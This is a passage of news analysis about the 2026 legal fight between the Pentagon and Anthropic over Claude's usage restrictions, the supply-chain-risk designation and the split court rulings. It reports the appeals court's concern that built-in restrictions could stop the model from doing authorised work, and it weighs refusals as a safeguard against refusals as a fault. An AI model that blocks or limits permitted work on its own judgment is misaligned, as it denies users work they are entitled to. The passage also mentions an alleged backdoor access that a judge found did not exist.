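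Trump signed the memorandum in June, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in talks over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon argued that once it has acquired a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor shouldn't decide how the military operates.

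Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool that may not carry out an order, and in a democracy elected officials, not companies, decide how the armed forces fight. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer where its product is unreliable. A company can also normally choose not to sell something for a use it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

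On 27 February Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors were also to cut commercial ties with it. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology. Anthropic's Claude was so deeply embedded in military systems that the Pentagon kept using it in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

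Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., and the two courts reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models after the Pentagon installed them. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access, and that the government wanted to punish the company for criticising officials. She wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

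The Washington case concerned a parallel designation under a different rule. On 25 September the appeals court there upheld it by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions. But the company had admitted building restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add others to stop the model from doing authorised work. They held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from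 the rest of the government. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

Engineers could have settled part of this dispute before the Pentagon acted by examining the installation to see whether a company can access a model on a military network. According to Mondaq, Lin found that the department had misunderstood how the technology works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked.

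A misuse tester counts a model's refusal to help plan an attack as a safeguard, but a military buyer may count it as a fault. A developer that sells to both the public and the Pentagon might therefore have to make separate versions, and the agencies would then have to test both. The developer would also need to know whether an official who asks for weaker refusals wants them for testing or for operations.

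There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced a test result or caused Fable 5's suspension in June. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the suspension suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after its own, a difference that may be explained by Fable already being on sale. A published account of the government's findings would have made it easier to tell.
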